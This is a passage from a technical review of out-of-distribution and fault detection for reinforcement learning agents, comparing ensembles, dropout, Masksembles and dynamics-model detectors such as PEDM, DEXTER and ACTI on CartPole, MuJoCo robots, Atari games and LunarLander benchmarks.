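Sedlmeier and colleagues' ensembles and Sharma's Doom ensemble differ in ways that could produce opposite results. Sedlmeier and colleagues' bootstrap heads shared their hidden layers and learned from one agent's experience, so their outputs were likely to agree on familiar observations. They detected changes well even when every head trained on all the data, so the success didn't depend on giving the heads different samples. Sharma's ensemble members trained independently, without shared layers or experience. Training five heads on shared Doom experience would test whether this difference explains the results.

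Another comparison, *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake et al., 2022), gives less support to ensembles in general. It tested DQN agents that used either dropout with 80 passes or an ensemble of 80 networks. The agents were trained on CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip up to a certain height. The OOD test replaced every observation with random numbers from a standard normal distribution.

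Such observations should be easy to recognize. On CartPole, about 79% of the random pole angles are beyond 15 degrees, the limit at which an episode ends in this version of the task. Yet dropout and the ensemble both had poor detection scores, averaged over five training runs. Their uncertainty on the training environment also did not settle at a lower level during training, whereas the uncertainty of Sedlmeier and colleagues' bootstrap heads had fallen. Since the observations were pure noise, the first assumption clearly held, so the problem must be the link between unfamiliarity and the spread.

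Charpentier and colleagues got much better detection from two methods designed to give high uncertainty far from the training data. Deep kernel learning feeds the network's internal representation of an observation into a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from known examples. A posterior network estimates how dense the training data are around that representation. Both methods need only one pass through one network, so dropout with 80 passes and the ensemble of 80 networks used more computation and gave worse detection.

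The ensemble also struggled to keep its reward high on CartPole when it explored by making occasional random moves. As with Doom, its poor detection may be partly due to poor training. But dropout also did badly, so the ensemble's training can't explain the whole result.

More recent work has not settled which of the two methods is better. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on LunarLander in 2026. One was an ensemble, but its members predict the next state instead of Q-values, and none of the eight uses dropout.

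## Uncertainty in agents trained with PPO

The policy network of an agent trained with PPO gives a probability π(a | s) for each discrete action a in state s. For continuous actions, it usually outputs the mean of a normal distribution from which the agent draws its action. A separate output estimates the state's value V(s), the expected total discounted reward from s under the current policy. The agent has no Q-values, so a detector cannot measure their spread.

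### Three possible scores

The entropy of the action distribution,

H = −Σ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s),

measures how random the agent's choice is. It needs only one pass through one network. The other two scores need several sampled policies or value estimates, from dropout masks or ensemble members. Policy disagreement is the standard deviation of each action's output across the sampled policies, averaged over the actions. Value spread is the standard deviation of the estimates of V(s).

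Entropy and disagreement can give opposite answers. Suppose a detector samples four policies for a choice between left and right:

| Probability of left in the four policies | Average entropy of one policy | Entropy of the averaged policy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The first row could describe a nearly upright pole in CartPole, where the two pushes are about equally good even if the observation is familiar. In the second row, each policy is confident but the policies disagree, which is the desired result for an unfamiliar observation. A single policy from that row would have low entropy, so the observation would not be flagged. Averaging the policies before computing the entropy doesn't distinguish the rows, because the result is 1 in both.

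Bykovets and colleagues reject entropy partly for this reason. They also note that PPO training often includes an entropy bonus, so the score depends on the size of that bonus. With continuous actions, entropy may carry no information. In their agents, the action distribution has the same standard deviation in every state, so its entropy is also constant, and the AUC of a single policy's entropy would be exactly 0.5.

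A disagreement score can also mislead if it is calculated from logits, the numbers that a network converts into probabilities. Bykovets and colleagues' formula for discrete actions uses logits. If one network outputs (1, 0) and another outputs (6, 5), their probabilities are identical, but the standard deviation of each action's logits is 2.5. PPO's policy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does nothing to remove such a shift between separate networks. An appendix to the paper by Bykovets and colleagues describes the score as a standard deviation of probabilities instead, which would avoid the problem.

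### Entropy in practice

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested policy entropy as a way to detect OOD observations in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*. They reasoned that an agent learns to act less randomly in situations it trains on. Their PPO agents played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Each agent trained on four levels, and observations from new levels counted as OOD. They kept the 8 of 40 agents that reached the maximum reward.

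The trained policies had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.76. Snapshots taken after the first of 150 updates did better, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.78. This does not fit the original reasoning well, since those policies had barely begun to learn. Perhaps further training makes a policy confident on new levels too, because those levels contain the same kinds of obstacles and enemies. A designer could keep the early snapshot as a detector and let the trained policy choose the actions, but an AUC of 0.78 would still mean many false alarms. On four Atari games, Bykovets and colleagues found AUCs of only 0.45 to 0.53 for entropy.

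Entropy can still happen to track how familiar a task is. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which studies robot policies trained without PPO, explains that one policy's entropy is by design unable to represent epistemic uncertainty. Yet that entropy tracked how many demonstrations of each task the training data contained, with a rank correlation of 0.64, because the policy's actions happened to vary more on tasks with no demonstrations. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) uses entropy to decide when a PPO agent in training should ask a vision-language model which action to take. A rough signal may be enough there, since a needless question adds only one query.

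### Why dropout disturbs PPO

Disagreement and value spread require several predictions, and dropout is the cheapest way to get them. Unfortunately, it interferes with how PPO learns. A PPO agent acts for a while, stores its actions and their probabilities, and then updates its network several times on these data. Each update uses the ratio

r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

which shows how much the probability of the stored action has changed. PPO clips the ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, so that an example stops affecting the update once the action's probability has moved far enough in the intended direction.

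With dropout, the ratio can change before the agent has learned anything:

1. While the agent acts, dropout draws a mask under which pushing right has a probability of 0.3. The agent pushes right and stores 0.3.
2. During the update, dropout draws a different mask for the same observation. With exactly the same weights, pushing right now has a probability of 0.6.
3. The ratio is 2, as if training had doubled the probability.
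4. If the push turned out better than expected, clipping cancels the example. If it turned out worse, the example counts twice as much as it would at a ratio of 1.

Many versions of PPO also stop an update when the KL divergence between the old and new policies exceeds a threshold such as 0.01. In this example, the divergence is 0.18 before any learning. Hausknecht and Wagener (2022) found in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that dropout often triggered this rule immediately, so the agent learned nothing. They had to switch the rule off to train ordinary PPO with dropout.

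Even mild dropout can change an agent's choices. In untrained networks with four discrete actions, two random masks gave different preferred actions 18% of the time at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 51% of the time at 0.25.

Hausknecht and Wagener's remedy, consistent dropout, stores each mask with its observation and action and applies it again during the update. The ratio then starts at 1, and only changes in the weights can move it. The mathematics is simple if one treats the mask m as part of what the policy chooses:

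π(a, m | s) = p(m) π(a | s, m).

The mask probability p(m) does not depend on the weights, so it contributes nothing to the gradient of log π(a, m | s). Computing the gradient under the stored mask therefore gives an unbiased policy gradient. Averaging over many fresh masks would also be correct in theory, but even with 100 masks the gradients were so noisy that training became highly unstable.

The table shows reward during training as a share of what PPO earned without dropout, on three simulated robots:

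| Robot | Dropout rate | New masks | Reused masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 61% | 95% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 7% | 55% |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 108% | 104% |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 31% | 108% |
| Walker2d | 0.1 | 27% | 91% |
| Walker2d | 0.5 | 2% | 40% |

The benefit of reusing masks was smaller and less consistent on three Atari games. On Breakout at a rate of 0.5, reusing masks gave less reward than drawing new ones (28% against 53%).

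The agents trained with reused masks received more reward when dropout was off during evaluation, by an average of 2% at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 46% at 0.5. Detection requires dropout, but the agent could choose its action from one pass without dropout and calculate the spread from additional passes with it. Hausknecht and Wagener measured only reward, so it is not known whether consistent dropout also improves detection.

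### Masksembles

Masksembles uses a small fixed set of masks, whereas dropout draws a new random mask each time. Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) as a compromise between dropout and ensembles. Each mask defines one submodel, whose units repeatedly train together. Under dropout, every unit has to work with any random selection of the others, which Durasov and colleagues think makes the predictions too similar.

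The designer sets the number of masks N, the number of units M that each mask keeps, and a scale S that controls their overlap. The layer has about M × S units. Two masks share about M/S of them, so the shared units make up roughly

1/(2S − 1)

of all the units that either mask keeps. With M = 100 and S = 2, the layer has 200 units and two masks share about 50, or a third of the 150 they use between them. At S = 1 all the masks are identical and the method reduces to a single network. As S grows, the masks stop overlapping and the submodels become more like a separate ensemble. With S fixed and ever more masks, the method approaches ordinary dropout at a rate of 1 − 1/S.

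### A test on robots and Atari games

In 2022, Bykovets and colleagues compared Masksembles with MC dropout, MC DropConnect and ensembles on PPO agents. Their definition of in-distribution depends on the training algorithm. Unlike DQN, PPO learns only from its current policy's experience, so its networks can forget states that the policy no longer visits. Bykovets and colleagues therefore count only states near the current policy's own trajectories as in-distribution for PPO. By this definition, a ten-degree lean of the pole is OOD for a PPO agent that has mastered CartPole.

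They used four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and four Atari games. For the robots, they randomly altered gravity, wind, friction and the size of body parts, then ran each agent in the altered simulator. The main text describes 50 random configurations run for 100 steps each, but an appendix describes 5. For the games, they took OOD screens from recordings of people playing advanced levels that the agents had never reached.

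Every method made four predictions per observation. The methods used the same settings as ordinary PPO agents, except for a few changes in layer size. The table gives each method's reward as a fraction of an ordinary PPO agent's reward, averaged over three training runs.

| Environment | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble | Masksembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 66% | 21% | 23% | 87% |
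| Ant | 48% | 31% | 19% | 94% |
| Walker2d | 22% | 29% | 4% | 79% |
| Swimmer | 44% | 28% | 15% | 85% |
| Seaquest | 88% | 77% | 3% | 90% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 90% | 71% | 9% | 77% |
| Berzerk | 96% | 109% | 44% | 111% |
| Space Invaders | 82% | 88% | 31% | 68% |

The AUCs below are for value spread first and policy disagreement second:

| Environment | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble | Masksembles |
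|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.74 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Ant | 0.31 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.17 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.84 |
| Walker2d | 0.40 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.28 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.76 / 0.70 |
| Swimmer | 0.87 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.48 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.85 |
| Seaquest | 0.81 / 0.91 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.93 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.40 | 0.73 / 0.86 |
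| Berzerk | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.78 / 0.77 |
| Space Invaders | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 |

Masksembles averages about 0.77 on both scores, while the other methods average between 0.56 and 0.64. It is also the only method that never ranks observations in reverse. But under the equal-variance model, a detector with an AUC of 0.77 that catches 95% of OOD observations would also flag about 73% of familiar ones.

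The ensemble's AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98 on Walker2d are the highest in the table, but they are weak evidence of good detection because the agent earned 4% of the normal reward. Bykovets and colleagues explain that its policy had collapsed and produced in-distribution data with almost no variety, so any other data was easy to distinguish from it.

Dropout's poor average comes almost entirely from the robots. On the four games it averages 0.72 on both scores, close to the 0.73 and 0.75 of Masksembles. On the robots it averages 0.50 and 0.53, against 0.81 and 0.78 for Masksembles. Its reward is also lower on the robots, at 22% to 66%, compared with 82% to 96% on the games. Hausknecht and Wagener also saw large losses from dropout on two of these robots, and reusing masks recovered much of the reward. Since Bykovets and colleagues don't mention reusing masks, dropout may have detected badly on the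 robots because the agents trained badly. Repeating the experiment with consistent dropout could test this.

Value spread can also be high for reasons other than unfamiliarity. On Ant, it was high at the start of ordinary episodes, when the robot drops from the air and no action makes much difference. A detector with a fixed threshold might raise a false alarm at the start of each episode.

### Why the ensembles failed

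Sharing experience worked for the Q-value ensembles in the gridworld and LunarLander, but seems to have harmed the PPO ensemble. Its four members collected experience in separate copies of the environment and all trained on the combined data, so about three-quarters of each member's data came from other members' policies. DQN can learn from such data, but PPO is designed for data collected with nearly the same policy it is updating. Bykovets and colleagues suggest that the differences between the members kept them from converging.

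They also tried training the members separately, with a quarter of the experience each. On Swimmer, single members earned an average reward of 171, but combining their actions earned 0.4. One policy may bend a joint left while another bends it right, so the average hardly moves it. Detection was no better, with AUCs across four environments of 0.16 to 0.34 for value spread and 0.36 to 0.67 for policy disagreement.

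An ensemble of value networks with a single policy would avoid both problems, because all its members could estimate the value of the same policy from the same data. A baseline in *AdaGamma* (2026) adds a second value network to PPO in this way, but uses the disagreement between the two to adjust the discount factor. *BCPPO* (2026), a variant of PPO for safer behavior, trains several networks to predict future costs and penalizes actions on which they disagree. The paper cautions that disagreement can reflect unstable training as well as limited data.

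### Tests on actor-critic agents since 2025

PPO and DDPG are both actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy alongside a network that estimates value. In Prashant and colleagues' 2025 test, which also used actor-critic agents, dropout had an AUC of 0.376 on Ant with altered physics, close to the 0.31 and 0.43 found here. In both studies, dropout tended to give higher uncertainty for this robot's normal behavior than for its behavior under altered physics.

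*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* measures how much several Q-value networks disagree on a small set of recordings from the target environment before deployment. If the variance is above a threshold, the method widens the range of simulated conditions and continues training. Judging a whole set of recordings is easier than judging each observation. The method can also train on data from other policies, so it avoids PPO's difficulty with shared experience.

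In a study that followed their LunarLander test, Mittag and colleagues evaluated detectors on agents trained with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm derived from DDPG. An ensemble that predicts the next state had average AUCs of 0.905 on HalfCheetah and 0.912 on Ant. Most of the faults were in the sensors, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Bykovets and colleagues. Such an ensemble is trained on recorded transitions after the agent is trained, so a designer could add one to a PPO agent without changing its training or reducing its reward.

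## Faults in the dynamics and over time

Some faults leave each observation looking normal on its own. Suppose CartPole's readings start to arrive three steps (0.06 seconds) late. Each reading was correct when the sensor took it, so detectors that score one observation at a time, including all those based on the spread of Q-values, find nothing unusual.

A detector can find the delay only by comparing the readings with the actions. With the delay, the agent's log for step t contains the reading from step t − 3, the push from step t, and then the reading from step t − 2. But the push at step t − 3 caused the movement between those two readings. If the agent pushed right at step t − 3 and left at step t, the cart in the log gains about 0.20 meters per second to the right after a push to the left.

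A dynamics model, which learns from normal recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action, can detect this. It predicts that the cart's velocity will change by −0.20, but the logged change is +0.20, so the prediction is off by 0.40. When the two pushes are the same, however, the logged transition exactly matches an ordinary one. If the agent pushed at random, this would happen half the time, so even an ideal detector that judges one transition at a time would have an AUC of only 0.75.

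Altered dynamics can cause prediction errors from the first step. With the pole four times longer, a model trained on the standard pole predicts an angular velocity of −0.29 radians per second after the first push, but the actual value is −0.07. With the heavier Pendulum arm, the predicted velocity is off by 0.24 after one step of full torque, even though similar velocities occurred in training.

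### Disagreement and prediction error

The ensembles in this section are dynamics ensembles, whose members predict the next state. In 2021, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested agent ensembles, whose members predict Q-values or actions. Because the two types learn different tasks from different targets, we can't use results from dynamics ensembles to rank agent ensembles directly.

A dynamics ensemble can provide two scores. The members' disagreement is available before the next state arrives, while their prediction error compares their predictions with that state once it arrives. In the long-pole example, all members have learned that a push from rest gives about −0.29, so their disagreement is close to zero. Only the prediction error shows that the pole has changed. Disagreement depends only on the current state and action, so it has the same weakness as the spread of Q-values.

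### PEDM, step by step

Haider and colleagues built their 2023 detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), on prediction error:

1. Record the trained agent for 50 episodes in its training environment, and hold back a tenth of the data.
2. Train five networks with different starting weights, each on its own random resample of the recordings. For every number in the next state s′, each network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ².
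3. At each step of operation, draw 200 possible next states from each network's predicted distribution, which makes 1,000 in total.
4. Calculate the mean squared difference between each of them and the actual next state.
5. Use the smallest difference as the score, and raise an alarm if it reaches the highest score on the held-back data.

The networks learn by minimizing

log σ² / 2 + (s′ − μ)² / (2σ²),

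which rewards a small variance where the outcome is predictable and a large one where it is random. Sampling then makes the score tolerant of ordinary randomness. Suppose the networks predict an angular velocity of −0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The closest of 1,000 samples to an actual value of −0.07 will be about −0.23, so a clear error remains. If gusts of wind had raised the standard deviation to 0.2 in training, some samples would land almost exactly on −0.07, and the score would be close to zero.

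Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated robots, including a version of CartPole with continuous actions. They made the robots' bodies heavier, distorted their actions or applied an outside force. The table gives the average AUCs for severe disturbances. The last column gives results for the same ensemble when the score is the variance of its 1,000 samples instead of their error.

| Environment | Best other detector | PEDM | Variance of PEDM's predictions |
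|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Pusher | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Reacher | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

CartPole gives the clearest evidence for checking predictions. The agent coped well with the disturbances, losing only 2% of its reward, so it mostly stayed in familiar states. A detector that measured the distance to the nearest training observations had an AUC of 0.49, which rose to 0.65 when the detector also used the action and the next state.

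The variance did no better than chance on CartPole and Reacher. Haider and colleagues suspect that the members often make similar, overconfident errors in disturbed states. The long-pole example also suggests a simpler cause. The members may agree, correctly, because the state and action are familiar from training.

When the disturbances were only 1%, PEDM's AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.58. The agents' rewards hardly changed, so missing these disturbances would do little harm. PEDM has not been compared with a Q-value ensemble in this test because the available method, UBOOD, couldn't handle continuous actions.

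### Errors that persist over several steps

A detector that checks one transition at a time can miss a persistent sensor fault. Suppose a faulty sensor adds half a meter to every position reading. CartPole's physics doesn't depend on the cart's position, so predictions from the shifted readings remain correct, except when the fault begins. Haider and colleagues found that PEDM had an AUC of only 0.57 for sensor drift on CartPole, compared with 1.00 for independent random noise.

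Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER to detect errors that are correlated over time. For each number in the observation, it takes a window of recent values and calculates 794 features, such as the median, the autocorrelation and the frequency content. A separate isolation forest scores the features for each number, and DEXTER averages the scores. An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random values and treats a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

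An extension, DEXTER+C, adds a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which collects evidence over time. In its basic form, the sum is

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k),

where e_t is the score at step t, ν its normal average and k a margin for ordinary variation. With ν = 1 and k = 0.5, a run of scores of 1.8 adds 0.3 per step, so the sum reaches a threshold of 3 after ten steps. A detector that applied the same threshold to single scores would never raise an alarm.

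*DEEDEE* replaces DEXTER's 794 features with two: the average of the last ten values, and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the rest of the window. Its tests cover correlated noise as well as the disturbances from the PEDM study.

| Change | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, light sensor noise, each value depends on the last | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Reacher, strong sensor noise, each value depends on the last | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
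| Reacher, strong sensor noise, each value depends on the last two | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Reacher, constant added to every action | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Reacher, heavier body | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

DEEDEE had a higher AUC than PEDM in 11 of the 12 tests with correlated sensor noise. PEDM was much better at detecting altered actions on Reacher, where the fault directly changes the result of each command. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining DEXTER+C with a version of PEDM that also uses a cumulative sum, which is consistent with these results. DEEDEE also trains much faster, taking about 2 seconds in one comparison, against 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

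### Score drift

These studies compare scores before and after a fault within the same episode. That can mislead, because a score may rise or fall during an episode even when nothing is wrong. A spacecraft's movements may become harder to predict as it nears the ground, for example. The following scores are invented, and the faults begin at step 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
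| No fault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fault that the detector can't see | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fault that adds 1.5 to the score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Comparing steps 4 to 6 with steps 1 to 3 gives an AUC of 1 for both faults, although only the second is visible to the detector. A matched-time comparison sets the scores from steps 4 to 6 of the faulty episode against those from the same steps of a fault-free episode with the same random seed. It gives an AUC of 0.50 for the first fault and 0.89 for the second.

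Matching removes the false credit for drift, but drift can still hide a weak fault. If a fault added only 0.5, every faulty score would be higher than the fault-free score at the same step. But the AUC would be only 0.67, because it also compares scores from different steps, such as a faulty 4.5 with a fault-free 6.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues compared detectors' AUCs within episodes and with matched times on LunarLander. The largest drop was for a detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which estimates how quickly similar trajectories move apart. Its AUC fell from 0.901 within episodes to 0.539 with matched times, while PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874. They also labeled the later part of fault-free episodes as faulty, which should give an AUC of 0.5. The Lyapunov detector reached 0.812, and five others, including PEDM and ensemble disagreement, scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

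Drift can also lower an AUC. In the PEDM study, the robots in CartPole and Pusher move to a stable position and then stay there. Detectors that flag rare observations gave their highest scores to this opening phase, before most faults began. With disturbances of 1%, some of their AUCs were as low as 0.23.

The results for Pusher in *DEEDEE* may have a similar problem. DEEDEE's AUCs were 0.84 or 0.85 for all five disturbances of 1%, and between 0.76 and 0.85 for the severe ones. A detector that responded to the disturbances should detect the severe ones much more easily. A score that changes with time would produce this pattern. Running the detector on fault-free episodes would show whether its score changes this way.

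### Nine faults on LunarLander

*OOD-RL-Bench* uses one DQN agent, trained on LunarLander-v3. The agent observes its position, velocity, tilt and rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes and tested them on 20 episodes per fault. Each fault started a third of the way through the 500-step episode.

They applied five faults to stored recordings and four in the running simulator, where the fault can affect the agent's later actions. The table gives the best detector for each fault, with matched-time AUCs.

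| Fault | What happens | Best detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Some readings become zero | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Correlation break | Some readings change places in time | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and vary more | State density | 0.997 |
| Delay | Readings arrive up to ten steps late | PEDM | 0.697 |
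| Stuck actuator | An engine command repeats | State density | 0.919 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every movement is too large | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Movements are too large when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |

Most sensor faults were easy to detect, but delay was not. Mittag and colleagues added the delay to finished recordings, so the agent never acted on a late reading. In a real spacecraft, the agent would act on late readings, and its mistimed corrections might lead to unusual states that are easier to detect.

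The state-density detector, which flags only rare states, was best at detecting the stuck actuator. A stuck engine quickly takes the spacecraft to states it seldom visits, so the fault soon shows up in single observations. PEDM did worse, although it might be expected to make large prediction errors because it receives the command the agent gave rather than the one the engine carried out.

No detector was best on every measure. These are averages over the nine faults:

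| Detector | AUC | FPR at 95% TPR | Steps until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
| State density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 |

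PEDM was slow to detect faults because its threshold was strict (see the section on AUC). For action-dependent dynamics, it raised no alarm in the 334 steps after the fault began. Haider and colleagues had already seen this problem on HalfCheetah, where longer episodes give more normal data and therefore a higher threshold. The F1 was 0.60 with that threshold and 0.83 with one set at the average normal score.

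Detectors with similar AUCs can differ greatly in how quickly they detect a fault. With scaled dynamics, the time-series detector had a slightly lower AUC than PEDM (0.899 against 0.927), but it raised the alarm after 27 steps on average instead of 297.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

*OOD-RL-Bench* covers a single agent in a single environment. In their follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues trained ten agents in each of six environments: LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They compared fifteen detectors, including a new one called ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility).

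They also chose the strength of each fault before running any detector, based only on how much the fault changed the recordings, so they could not pick strengths that favored their own method. Only sensor noise, sensor dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator passed the checks in all six environments. The main results therefore provide little evidence about delay or altered dynamics.

ACTI uses two networks. A forward model q_f predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a backward model q_r estimates the current state from the next state and action. The raw score is

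i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t).

The idea was that a transition which is hard to predict in both directions lowers both terms, so the difficulty cancels out. ACTI then corrects for drift by comparing i_t with its mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at the same step of normal episodes:

z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t).

For example, if i_t is 9 at step 300, where it normally averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, z_t is 2.5. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z_t.

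ACTI had the highest average AUC, 0.958 compared with 0.917 for PEDM, and scored a transition in 1.7 microseconds instead of 222. But its backward model added no measurable benefit. The AUC of a control with only the forward model did not differ significantly from ACTI's (p = 0.42), and the control raised alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend using this simpler version.

Averaging over 20 steps made the biggest difference. At the middle fault strength, it raised the AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 but delayed the alarm by four steps. That gain of 0.040 roughly equals ACTI's overall lead over PEDM, which has no such averaging, so PEDM might come close to ACTI if it were averaged the same way. Correcting for drift at each step added 0.009 to the AUC and triggered the alarm 16 steps earlier. Neither technique needs a dynamics model, so a designer could apply both to the spread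 of an agent's Q-values, though they might help less there.

The follow-up also shows that an experiment can easily exaggerate a result. In a pilot with one agent and comparisons within episodes, giving the models the action seemed to raise the AUC by 0.09. With matched times and ten agents per environment, the gain was 0.010. When Mittag and colleagues labeled the later part of fault-free episodes as faulty, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI but not ensemble disagreement, significantly separated it from the earlier part.

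The follow-up set nearly every threshold so that 95% of normal scores were below it. PEDM then took 12.5 steps to raise an alarm, far fewer than before, although the faults and environments also differed. Such a threshold causes false alarms on about 5% of normal steps, or about 25 in a 500-step episode.

### Where disagreement fails

In the follow-up, ensemble disagreement had an average AUC of 0.864, an FPR at 95% TPR of 0.345 and a delay of 27 steps. These figures are better than those in *OOD-RL-Bench*, but three of the four faults alter the readings themselves, which makes them easier to detect. Mittag and colleagues also tested other faults in the environments where those faults had passed the checks. The table compares disagreement with two detectors that use prediction error, one of which uses a single network.

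| Test | Ensemble disagreement | Single network's error | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four main faults, six environments | 0.864 | 0.911 | 0.917 |
| LunarLander, delay | 0.518 | 0.688 | 0.733 |
| LunarLander, scaled dynamics | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.790 |
| Acrobot, scaled dynamics | 0.587 | 0.868 | 0.948 |
| Breakout, scaled dynamics | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.727 |

On LunarLander, disagreement performed close to chance on both faults. On the four main faults, checking a single network's predictions worked better than only comparing the predictions of an ensemble's members with one another, even though the ensemble had five times as many weights. PEDM's additional networks and samples helped little on those four faults but considerably on the dynamics faults in LunarLander and Acrobot. Breakout was an exception, perhaps because its altered dynamics produced unfamiliar images.

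Neither benchmark tests MC dropout, MC DropConnect or an ensemble of Q-networks. These detectors might do better or worse than the dynamics ensemble on sensor faults, but delay and altered dynamics would probably still be hard for them to detect.

The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run, because Mittag and colleagues have published the LunarLander agent and the code. Adding a detector takes only two functions, one to train it on normal recordings and one to score new recordings. A researcher could train Q-networks with dropout, with DropConnect and as an ensemble on the same normal recordings, then score the same faulty episodes with each.
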